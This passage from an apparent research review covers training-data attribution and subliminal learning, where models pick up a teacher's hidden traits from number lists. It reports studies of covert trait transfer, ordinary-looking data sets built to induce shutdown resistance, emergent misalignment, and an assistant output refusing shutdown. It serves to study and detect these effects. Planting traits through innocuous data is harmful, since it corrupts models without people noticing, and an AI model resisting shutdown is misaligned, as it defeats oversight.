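A squared length can't be negative, whether the input is a question about owls or a list of numbers. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs for that input. If the student starts from different parameters, the gap between the two models isn't small, so $J\Delta$ doesn't describe the difference in their outputs and the argument fails.

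The theorem doesn't fully explain the owl experiment. A system prompt leaves the teacher's parameters unchanged, so the theorem applies only if some small parameter change would have nearly the same effect as the prompt. The theorem also guarantees very little movement in the right direction, since the step could be almost at right angles to $\Delta$.

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how far the step points away from the teacher's trait. They simplified the problem by giving the teacher its trait through a single vector $\Delta$ added to the model's internal activations. The student, with all its other parameters frozen, had to learn this vector from the teacher's numbers. The average gradient at the start is then about $-F\Delta$, where $F$, the Fisher matrix, measures how strongly a change in each direction would alter the model's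 predictions on the number lists.

Suppose $\Delta=(0.1,\,1)$ and $F$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.04, so the numbers are much more sensitive to the first coordinate. The student's first step goes along $(0.4,\,0.04)$, about 79 degrees away from the teacher's vector. Multiplying $(0.4,\,0.04)$ by $F^{-1}$ gives $(0.1,\,1)$ again.

Chen and colleagues found this distortion in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The first gradient aligned poorly with the teacher's vector for all five animals they tried, and applying a damped inverse of $F$ improved the alignment considerably. They chose the damping by checking the result against the known vector, so the experiment tests the theory but does not provide a way to find an unknown trait.

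The same inverse appears in influence functions. Let $g'$ be the gradient of the loss on the target output "owl". The plain gradient product of the target and an average piece of number data is $-g'^{\top}F\Delta$. If the curvature correction used $F$ as its matrix, the score would become

$$g'^{\top}F^{-1}(-F\Delta)=-g'^{\top}\Delta.$$

This is, to a first approximation, how much lower the teacher's loss on "owl" is than the original model's. So the corrected score for the numbers would measure the trait, while the plain product measures a distorted version of it. In practice, researchers compute the curvature over a whole training set, not just the numbers, so the cancellation would be only partial.

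The inverse also magnifies noise. The teacher outputs only one of several plausible tokens at each position, so each list is a noisy sample of its probabilities. When Chen and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's full probabilities, it recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists. When they used only the chosen tokens, the student was still far from recovering the vector after tens of thousands of lists. In a run with 500 lists, the error was smallest after 100 training steps and then rose, because further training amplified the noise in directions of low curvature. With 8,000 lists, the error was smallest after 880 steps. Influence functions with light damping amplify noise in the same way.

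### The teacher's steering vector in the gradients

Hadley and Gultepe looked for the trait directly in the gradients of the data. They worked with the residual stream, a vector that a language model keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to this stream to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. To make one for each of 55 animals, they asked the model to talk about the animal, recorded the residual stream just before the answer, and subtracted the average over all 55.

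They then created teachers by adding an animal's vector to the residual stream instead of writing a system prompt, and collected 30,000 number lists from each teacher. Students trained on these lists came to prefer the teacher's animal. The experiments used two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

For the gradient test, Hadley and Gultepe used the original model, before any training on the numbers. They computed the gradient of its next-token loss with respect to the residual stream, averaged it over each dataset, and compared each average with the steering vectors. In Gemma, the mean gradient for each animal's dataset clearly correlated with that animal's steering vector. It also worked as a weak steering vector itself, moderately increasing the model's preference for the animal when added to the residual stream.

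Hadley and Gultepe averaged residual-stream activations over 512 lists from a steered teacher and over 512 lists from the unmodified model. The difference between the two averages was uncorrelated with the animal's vector, and steering the model with that difference had no coherent effect on its preferences.

This contrast makes sense given how the two quantities arise. Activations reflect the text the model has processed, and both datasets are ordinary-looking lists of numbers. The gradient starts from the difference between the model's prediction and the actual next token, so it reflects how the teacher's choices differ from the model's own.

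The finding matters for attribution because a layer's gradient product depends on backpropagated errors as well as activations. For a layer that writes into the residual stream, those errors are the gradient that Hadley and Gultepe measured. A hidden trait could therefore raise an attribution score through the errors, even if the activations look the same as those for any other list of numbers. But Hadley and Gultepe did not compute parameter gradients or attribution scores. They also averaged over whole datasets, so their result doesn't show that a single list would rank high.

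The correlation was weaker in Llama, where steering with the mean gradient had no coherent effect. For teachers with a system prompt, as in the original experiment, the gradients had no relevant effect in either model. Even in Gemma, the signal was too weak to identify the animal. When Hadley and Gultepe worked out which tokens the gradient would promote most, none were animal words. They acknowledge that they probably would not have identified the traits without the right steering vectors for comparison.

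In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a trace of the trait in the gradients when the teacher got its trait from a prompt. They defined the teacher's vector as the average change that the trait prompt makes to the residual stream, relative to a neutral prompt. They then compared the gradients on numbers from a cat-loving teacher with those on numbers from a neutral one. The difference had a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector, so a training step on the cat-loving teacher's numbers pushes the student further in that direction than a step on neutral numbers.

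The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they disagree about prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe's vector represents an animal as a topic of conversation, while Blank and colleagues' vector represents the prompt's effect on the model. Hadley and Gultepe also averaged the gradient over the numbers, whereas Blank and colleagues took it at the marker that opens the model's turn. The gradient on a prompted teacher's data may therefore point towards the effect of the prompt without pointing towards the animal as a topic.

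Blank and colleagues also tested whether the vector causes the transfer:

- When they removed the vector from a prompted teacher while it wrote numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait.
- When they used the vector in place of the prompt, students did acquire it.
- When they undid the change that training had made along the student's own learned vector, more than half of the trait disappeared.

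They do not claim that a single vector explains the whole effect. Hadley and Gultepe found that their prompted students preferred the right animal without imitating any one vector.

Whether the trait is transmitted also depends on the optimiser. In Blank and colleagues' language-model experiments, plain gradient descent failed to transmit it. A small fraction of parameters had such large gradients that they dominated every update. With Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately, the weaker signal affected training and the trait was transmitted. Blank and colleagues mention another group that succeeded with plain gradient descent after tuning, but could not reproduce the result. The plain gradient product estimates the effect of a plain gradient step, so the same few parameters may dominate an attribution score and hide the trait.

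### Which tokens, layers and contexts matter

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues located the signal within the number lists. Teachers with different favourite animals would choose the same next token at most positions. The paper calls the tokens at the other positions, about 5–18% of the total, divergence tokens. Training a student only on these tokens still transmitted the preference, while training it only on the others transmitted little or nothing.

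This result undermined an earlier explanation that certain numbers are entangled with certain animal names, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the trait when trained only on tokens without this link.

Only a small share of positions carry the signal, so most of a list's gradient has little to do with the trait. Schrodi and colleagues found that training a single early layer was enough to transmit the preference. An attribution method that uses only the last layers could therefore miss the part of the network where the student can most easily learn the trait.

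The effect is fragile. Paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppressed it, and so did mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers that had the same preference. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the effect depends on training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank limits how complex the correction can be. In their experiments, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks and vanished when training updated all the weights.

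That claim now looks too strong. Later work cited by Chen and colleagues found subliminal learning at every rank, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Training all the weights also produced it, but required far more examples. Rank therefore seems to affect how much data the student needs rather than whether the effect occurs.

Nief and colleagues' evidence about context is harder to dismiss. They trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using three system prompts, and tested each student under all three. The prompts were Qwen's default (which identifies the model as Qwen), one that identifies it as ChatGPT, and an empty prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the wolf at rank 32.

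| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
| None | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

A student trained as ChatGPT named the wolf almost every time when tested as ChatGPT and almost never when tested as Qwen. Nief and colleagues also applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, which recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

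The number lists and the question about animals share some visible text, the system prompt and the standard markers around each turn. An attribution score for "wolf" could depend heavily on those shared tokens, and gradients computed without the original system prompt might show no connection. But the shared prompt can't explain which animal the student prefers, because it is the same whatever the teacher's favourite is.

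### Meaning, noise and weak correlations

Researchers disagree about how a love of owls changes a list of numbers. The link could be one of meaning, as when a cat-loving model writes more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link is mostly an accident of the model's weights. To test this, they added random noise to the weights, then created both the teacher and the student from the same noisy copy. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer, but the transfer grew 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama.

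They acknowledge that this shows noise can help to carry a trait, not that it does so in the original models. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) proposes a more specific accidental cause, superposition, which Gorton and Lewis hold responsible for adversarial examples in images. If so, features for numbers would happen to overlap with features for liking animals. In two toy models, suppressing superposition also suppressed subliminal learning.

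However, some of the structure follows meaning. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how data from each teacher changed a student's preference for 30 traits of the same type, such as colours or cities. Numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The gains clustered among related traits in all 30 experimental conditions.

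Hadley and Gultepe expected no such pattern because, in their view, a teacher works much like a random network, so similar prompts need not produce similar data. Chen and colleagues' formula suggests how both findings could be right. If two related traits change the model by similar amounts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, then $F\Delta_1$ and $F\Delta_2$ are similar too, even if the connections that $F$ describes are meaningless. The numbers would then preserve the relation between emerald and green without containing anything a reader could associate with either.

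Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an account that doesn't require a special teacher. They start from the observation that a language model's log-probabilities have a simple approximate structure. For a system prompt $s$, a user prompt $p$ and a response $r$,

$$\log \Pr[r\mid p,s]\approx\langle\phi(s),\psi(p,r)\rangle,$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn text into vectors of about 10,000 numbers. An example favours a trait if the trait's system prompt makes the response more likely:

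$$\log\Pr[r\mid p,s]-\log\Pr[r\mid p]\approx\langle\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing),\,\psi(p,r)\rangle>0.$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty system prompt. Most examples have a tiny positive or negative correlation with any given trait, which no reader would notice, but many positive correlations in a dataset add up. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, apply this to the owl experiment. The teacher generated its numbers under the owl prompt, so that prompt tends to make them more likely. The average difference can't be negative, because it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are.

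The theory also predicts that ordinary data can have the same effect. Aden-Ali and colleagues scored existing pairs of preferred and rejected responses by how much a prompt for a trait strengthened the preference, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Students trained on English-only pairs chosen this way answered in Spanish. These effects carried over to other model families, as we would expect if $\psi$ is roughly the same for every model. But that makes it harder to explain why the effects of number lists usually don't carry over. The lists presumably correlate with the trait through the part of $\psi$ that models don't share.

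### Patterns in the data and patterns relative to a model

Non-robust image features and subliminal signals are both hidden from people, but in different ways. Networks with different architectures and random starting points learned from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images, so the patterns in those images do not depend on a particular network. Anyone could train a new network and discover that the patterns predict the label. A subliminal signal usually affects only a student that starts from the same base model as the teacher, so without that model there may be nothing to find in the numbers.

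In this respect, subliminal signals are closer to Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which exploited the quirks of one network. The difference is that a copy of the teacher's base model learns a real trait from the numbers.

There are reported exceptions in which traits passed between different models. Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to a shared starting checkpoint. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes positive sentiment, for example towards Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, passing between model families through normal-looking text.

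Normal-looking training data can also have side effects that are not specific to one model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automatically searched for small training sets that read like ordinary instruction data but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. They found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including resistance to being shut down. They optimised the sets on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many also worked on larger models and other model families.

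Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 sets identified a side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model did so in 86%. The text therefore contained evidence that a better reader could use, so patterns like these are hidden features only in the broader sense.

If a pattern is in the data itself, an investigator might find it by comparing the examples that attribution ranks highest, or by computing gradients with a smaller model. If it exists only relative to one model, gradients from a different model will probably miss it, and even the most careful reader would see only numbers in the data.

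### Tracing a trait back to the data

Subliminal learning shows that a correct attribution can look wrong. Suppose someone uses an attribution method to find out why an owl student answers "owl", and it returns lists of numbers. A person can read every character and find nothing that supports the answer, yet comparison with the control students shows that the teacher's numbers caused the preference. As with the relabelled images, filtering has removed any examples visibly related to the answer, so these experiments don't show that a list of numbers could outrank a text that mentions owls.

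It may also be hard to identify which lists were responsible for the trait. In Chen and colleagues' model, each token's gradient has a small part that consistently pushes towards the trait and a larger random part that depends on which plausible number the teacher wrote. If tokens are independent, the ratio of the summed consistent parts to the typical size of the summed random parts grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If that ratio is 0.01 for one token, it is about 0.05 for a list of 30 tokens and about 5.5 for 10,000 such lists together.

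The dataset as a whole therefore has a clear effect in this example, but the ranking of individual lists is mostly random. Lists from a neutral teacher would have almost the same spread of scores. The random part of a list's score reflects a real effect of training on that list, so the top-ranked list would influence the answer "owl", but that influence would have little to do with the teacher's preference for owls. Adding up scores over whole datasets would be more informative than inspecting the highest-ranked examples.

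Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) used this collective signal in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They had one teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks and trained a separate student on each task's data. They then looked for a direction in which all the students' weights had changed by a similar amount. To estimate it, they divided the average change by how much it varied between tasks, which suppressed task skills and left the trait. When they amplified this direction, the model mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. They found the trait without knowing it in advance or reading the data.

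No published study appears to have run a gradient-based attribution method on subliminal data. The closest is *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which examines emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Influence functions identified training examples that raised or lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and retraining confirmed the difference.

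The study could not establish why the influential examples were influential. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, but selecting data by those qualities worked less well than selecting it by influence. The most influential examples also differed from model to model. We would expect this if some of the relevant patterns exist only relative to a model, but errors in the influence estimates could also cause it.

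Even a correct ranking of the training data may miss part of what caused a trait. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin (2026) used a form of training in which a teacher model supervises the student on data that the teacher did not necessarily write. Changing the data while keeping the same teacher changed how much misalignment the student inherited, and the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most. An attribution method that scores only training examples cannot measure the teacher's contribution.

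## What attribution retrieves from language models

Language models train mostly on ordinary text, except in experiments such as those on subliminal learning. When researchers run attribution on models trained on ordinary text, many of the highest-ranked passages look unrelated to the target output at first but turn out to have a connection that a person can describe. This indirect relevance is the main alternative to hidden features as an explanation for strange rankings in language models.

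### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, compared four Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one target output, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, each of the 20 most influential passages shared a short string of words with the refusal but little else. One discussed whether an Israeli governing coalition had a right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the top passages shared few words with the refusal but had similar themes. In one, a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and in another, a man is dying of thirst in a desert.

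Other target outputs showed the same trend. For a word problem about selling clips, a top passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips that hold up a lift, while one for the largest model contained a step-by-step calculation of an average. When the shutdown conversation was translated into Korean and Turkish, the top English passages lost nearly all their influence on the smallest model. They lost much less on the largest, and shared words can't explain the influence that remained, because the languages differed.

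Anthropic's summary of the study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), reports that the lowest and highest layers mostly captured wording, while the middle layers captured themes. The choice of layers therefore affects how closely related a model's sources look to its output.

Grosse and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch. A passage lost nearly all its influence when its key phrases appeared in the reverse order, although a person would consider it just as relevant.

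These examples are suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues chose which ones to show. For the clips problem, they skipped five passages that only repeated words such as "add". One of their search methods began by shortlisting passages that shared distinctive words with the target, which would have excluded many passages with only a hidden connection. They checked their scores against a mathematical approximation rather than by retraining the model, so we don't know whether the passage about the man in the desert affected the model's answer.

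### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether the passages that influence a factual answer also state the fact. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text, then ranked every passage for each of about 5,400 facts. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradients, corrects them for curvature and scales them to the same length. They compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model.

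The first of two tests checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact, as judged by a separate language model. The second measured how much the correct answer's probability rose after one more training step on a top-ranked passage.

| Ranking method | Facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 |
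| Gradient product, lengths left in | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient product, lengths divided out | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much as training on the keyword search's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 points for the sentences TrackStar chose.

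The second test favours gradient methods because a gradient product estimates the effect of the kind of training step the test uses. It also measures influence only at the end of training. If the model learned a fact early on, it may already fit the sentences that state it, so another step on them would change little even if they were the original source. Chang and colleagues suggest that this happens with very common facts. The result therefore shows that TrackStar's rankings aren't pure error, but it doesn't show that the model learned its facts from passages that don't state them.

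The second row of the table, by contrast, is a clear case of strange top-ranked passages that had little influence. When Chang and colleagues did not normalize the gradients' lengths, long, irrelevant passages often ranked highest, and training on the top-ranked passages barely changed the model's answer.

They also examined the passages that TrackStar ranked highly. For facts whose two names appeared together between 100 and 1,000 times in the training text, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. Many of these passages could have helped the model guess:

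- The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed the city from the name.
- For a question about a person's native language, the top passage said that the person was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess.
- When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one top passage was a web page that repeated many times that an entry was available only in certain languages, including English.

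A few passages had no apparent connection to the fact. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. Chang and colleagues call such passages noise. They suspect that many weak matches within a long or repetitive passage can add up to a high score.

### Documents that show a method

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that influential documents may show how to reach an answer without containing it. They ranked 5 million training documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems.

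The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. They almost never contained the answer to the maths problems, although the 5 million documents included the answers to some of the steps. Many of the top documents instead applied a similar method to other numbers. For problems about the slope of a line, the top 100 included a document with the slope formula or code for 16 of the 20 problems with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. Someone searching for the numbers in the problem would have missed these documents.

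A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence the answers to others. This mostly did not happen with control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, so surface similarity is unlikely to be the main cause. However, Ruis and colleagues noticed that some of the correlation in influence seemed to come from how the steps were formatted, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that answer format affects gradients.

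As with the podcast, one result had no clear explanation. The larger model's top document for one maths problem was entirely unrelated to it, and Ruis and colleagues considered noise a possible cause. They also searched only a sample of 5 million documents from the training data, which may have left out more influential documents with a more obvious connection to the problem.

Indirect relevance doesn't seem to be a by-product of comparing gradients. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) estimated influence by learning adjustments to a model's activations that imitate the effects of training on different subsets of the data. They traced one model's flawed proof that the square root of 2 is irrational to proofs about the square and cube roots of 3. This is only one example, but it closely resembles what Ruis and colleagues found with gradients.

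### Splitting the corpus by a known property

In all these studies, researchers looked at the top passages and then judged whether they were relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues instead established beforehand which sentences a good method should find. They chose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns like "himself", and divided the training text into sentences with and without it. They trained one model on all the text and another only on the sentences without the property. If the first model prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself" and the second does not, the first model probably learned the difference from the removed sentences, so attribution should rank them highly.

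A ranking for the correct sentence alone could be full of sentences about boys or injuries. To avoid this, Sindlinger and colleagues calculated each training sentence's influence on the correct version $s^+$ and subtracted its influence on the incorrect version $s^-$:

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-).$$

For a standard influence function, the curvature correction and the training gradient are the same in both terms, so this equals

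$$\big[\nabla_\theta L(s^+,\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(s^-,\hat\theta)\big]^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The contrast cancels the part of the gradient that the two versions share. Suppose, ignoring curvature, that the correct version has gradient $(3,1)$ and the incorrect one $(3,-1)$, where the first coordinate comes from the words they share. A training sentence about boys with gradient $(1,0)$ scores 3 on the correct version, and a training sentence containing "himself" with gradient $(0,1)$ scores 1. Subtracting the incorrect version's gradient from the correct one's gives $(0,2)$, so the first sentence now scores 0 and the second scores 2. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because Sindlinger and colleagues also divided the gradients by their lengths.

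The contrast also cancels any hidden feature that the two versions share, such as style. It works well for finding the source of one particular difference, but it removes some of the influence that a search for hidden features would need to detect.

These scores come from three estimators applied to compressed gradients: K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim, which is cosine similarity without a curvature correction. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients of both the training and test sentences.

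### Recovery rates for grammar

Sindlinger and colleagues tested reflexives and three other grammatical constructions: "there" sentences with a quantifier ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars"), questions in which a noun follows the question word ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"), and polarity words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative. The table shows how many of the top ten sentences contained the relevant construction, for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. It covers only test pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

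| Construction | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Polarity words | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Questions with "which" and similar words | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on every construction, but a keyword search with the same contrast found reflexives in all of its top ten results. When K-FAC returned a sentence with the right construction, the sentence usually contained the word being tested, a match people can see. This happened for 96% of the reflexives and 79% of the polarity words.

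Outside such an experiment, people rarely have an incorrect version of the sentence to subtract. For reflexives and polarity words, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone recovered the construction much less often. An ordinary ranking would therefore contain even more sentences that seem irrelevant.

Sindlinger and colleagues read K-FAC's results to find out what the other top sentences shared with the target, then noted likely connections and counted them automatically. Most of those without the full construction had a partial cue. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model prefer "the boy hurt himself", because "his" also refers back to the boy. Similarly, a sentence with a negation but no polarity word could help with "anymore".

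They found no such cue in the rest. Averaged over the four constructions, about 46% of K-FAC's top ten sentences lacked the construction. If most of those had a partial cue, less than a quarter of all the top sentences were unexplained.

Some of that quarter may be sorting errors. In a sample checked by hand, the automatic filter caught only 62% of the relevant questions and 78% of the "there" sentences, so some top sentences counted as lacking the construction may have contained it.

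The partial cues may be less informative than they seem, because Sindlinger and colleagues chose the categories after looking at the results and did not report how often random sentences contain the same cues. Negation is common in English, so some sentences would contain it by chance.

### Recovery rates for facts

For facts, the relevant property was whether a sentence mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France. No estimator did well. For a model trained on general text, on average at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities, compared with at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

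For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences K-FAC retrieved mentioned only one of the two entities, 19% mentioned both, and 15% mentioned neither. Some of the sentences that mentioned neither still expressed the relation, with words such as "capital of".

Sentences that mention one entity are far more common than those that mention both, and they can make a name more likely as an answer without teaching the fact. The method also contributed to the result. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to dividing out the gradients' lengths, a step that keeps out long, irrelevant passages but gives a single mention more weight in a very short sentence.

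The filtered Wikipedia model provides separate evidence that facts can have indirect sources. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities of a fact, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. The filtered model still knew 398 of the 659 well-represented facts that the full model knew. It may have worked them out from related facts or general tendencies, although the filter may also have missed sentences that used other names.

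The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to name Warsaw instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But chance probably contributed, because Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed and the two models saw their data in different orders. Chance could also have caused losses, so some of the 261 facts that only the full model got right may not have depended on the removed sentences. For those facts, ranking other sentences higher would have been correct.

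The largest model had only 356 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model's answers would share less wording with their sources. Even in these small models, reflexives made up a larger share of the top sentences when there was less training data.

### Retraining without the indirect evidence

A partial cue is only a plausible reason for a high score. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether sentences that lack a construction help a model learn it. They trained five small models (67 million parameters each) on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 constructions, they ranked the sentences with an influence function that used a close relative of K-FAC. They then set aside every sentence that hand-written rules identified as containing the construction, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

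They retrained each model from the same starting point, with the remaining data in the same order, and tested it on sentence pairs not used in the ranking. For comparison, they removed either 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency or the 60,000 that best matched the test vocabulary in a keyword search. The table gives the average accuracy for four of the constructions.

| Construction | All data | Without random sentences | Without keyword matches | Without influential sentences |
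|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural verbs | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| "More than" and "at least" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for every construction in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that were influential for one construction reduced accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points, but by only 0.3 on any other.

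Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the influence. The keyword matches shared about twice as much vocabulary with the test pairs as the influential sentences did, yet removing the keyword matches usually had little effect. Structure explains more of the influence. Each rule for identifying a construction has several conditions, and a sentence can meet only some of them. For the 11 constructions where the comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the structural conditions at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of the random ones, with a median of 4.7.

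One influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The test pairs had a relative clause between the subject and the reflexive, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves." The ESPN sentence has no relative clause, but its reflexive also has to agree with the right noun. A reader comparing only subject matter would probably not connect the two sentences.

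This is better evidence for indirect relevance than Sindlinger and colleagues' partial cues. Other researchers wrote the rules for an earlier study, so nobody could have fitted them to the influential sentences. The random sentences also show how often a match occurs by chance.

However, some of the evidence was more direct than it sounds. Several rules detect a construction only if it contains words from a fixed list. One influential sentence for agreement between words such as "those" and their nouns contained "those products", a plain example of the construction that the rules missed because "products" was not on the list. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many examples the rules missed in this way.

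The largest losses are also hard to interpret. For sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy fell from 55.4%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, to 6.3%, so the retrained models almost always chose the wrong version. Dai and colleagues suggest that when models had barely learned a construction, removing the sentences may change how the models respond to the test's particular templates more than what they have learned about grammar.

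### What remains for hidden features

Indirect relevance is an alternative to only part of the hidden-feature explanation, because a shared sentence structure is a hidden feature in the broad sense until someone points it out. The two explanations differ over whether a well-informed person could ever name the connection. An expert should be able to predict some of the top sentences from their content if the influence is indirect but recognisable, but expertise won't help if the influence depends on a pattern that nobody can recognise in the text.

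The evidence so far mostly supports recognisable connections, but some results remain unexplained. Sindlinger and colleagues could not explain a minority of the top sentences for grammar. At most 15% of their top sentences for facts mentioned neither entity. Chang and colleagues found relatively few passages that were entirely irrelevant.

The remainder's apparent size depends partly on which connections researchers check for. For three of Dai and colleagues' constructions, the rule had only one structural condition, so any sentence that met it counted as direct evidence and none of the indirect evidence had a structural match. Removing the indirect evidence still lowered scores by 9.7 to 44.4 points more than removing random sentences did. For one of the three, verb agreement across a relative clause, 14% of the influential sentences were also influential for reflexives after a relative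 clause, so a finer set of rules might have identified what they shared.

The retrieved sentences also depend on the estimator. With the same model and test pairs, 50% of K-FAC's top sentences for the "which" questions contained the construction, but only 15% of TrackStar's did. An odd sentence that appears in only one of the two rankings may therefore reflect the estimator more than the model.

K-FAC recovered more of the removed constructions than GradSim, which has no curvature correction. Those constructions were rare but visible, so the extra weight that the correction gives to rare patterns doesn't necessarily make rankings stranger.

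Top-ranked sentences that people can't explain are evidence for hidden features only if we would expect fewer of them without such features. Some unrelated sentences rank near the top because of estimation error, and others because they rank high for almost every target output. If an estimator's errors alone would leave 20% of the top sentences unexplained, then finding 20% unexplained is no evidence for hidden features. Finding 30% would suggest them only if we knew the error rate well, and none of these studies measured it.

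Retraining could distinguish such errors from real influence. But Sindlinger and colleagues chose which sentences to remove based on their content, and Dai and colleagues removed explained and unexplained sentences together, so neither group tested whether the unexplained sentences had any influence of their own.

Finding a connection doesn't show what caused the influence either. Dai and colleagues' keyword matches were obviously connected to the test pairs but had almost no effect. Even a large increase in structural matches can leave most sentences unexplained. If 2% of random sentences matched, 4.7 times that rate would still be only 9.4%. The influential sentences as a group clearly shared more structure with the target than expected by chance, but their influence could also have come from features that no one has yet identified, whether or not people would recognise them.

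## What attribution retrieves from music and image generators

Researchers have compared resemblance and influence more directly in music generators than in language models. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed dividing a generator's revenue among musicians according to attribution scores, and tested whether similarity could be used instead. It found that similarity aligns poorly with influence, which is the result Han and colleagues cite.

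### Similar recordings and influential ones

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on 28,000 excerpts of pop melody and harmony, stored as notes rather than sound, and used it to generate 500 pieces. They then retrained it several times, leaving out a different random subset of the excerpts each time, and measured how much less probable each piece became. The table shows how well different attribution scores predicted those changes.

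| Score | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| LoGra (an influence function on compressed gradients) | 0.410 |
| TRAK | 0.366 |
| Share of matching notes in the aligned melodies | 0.068 |
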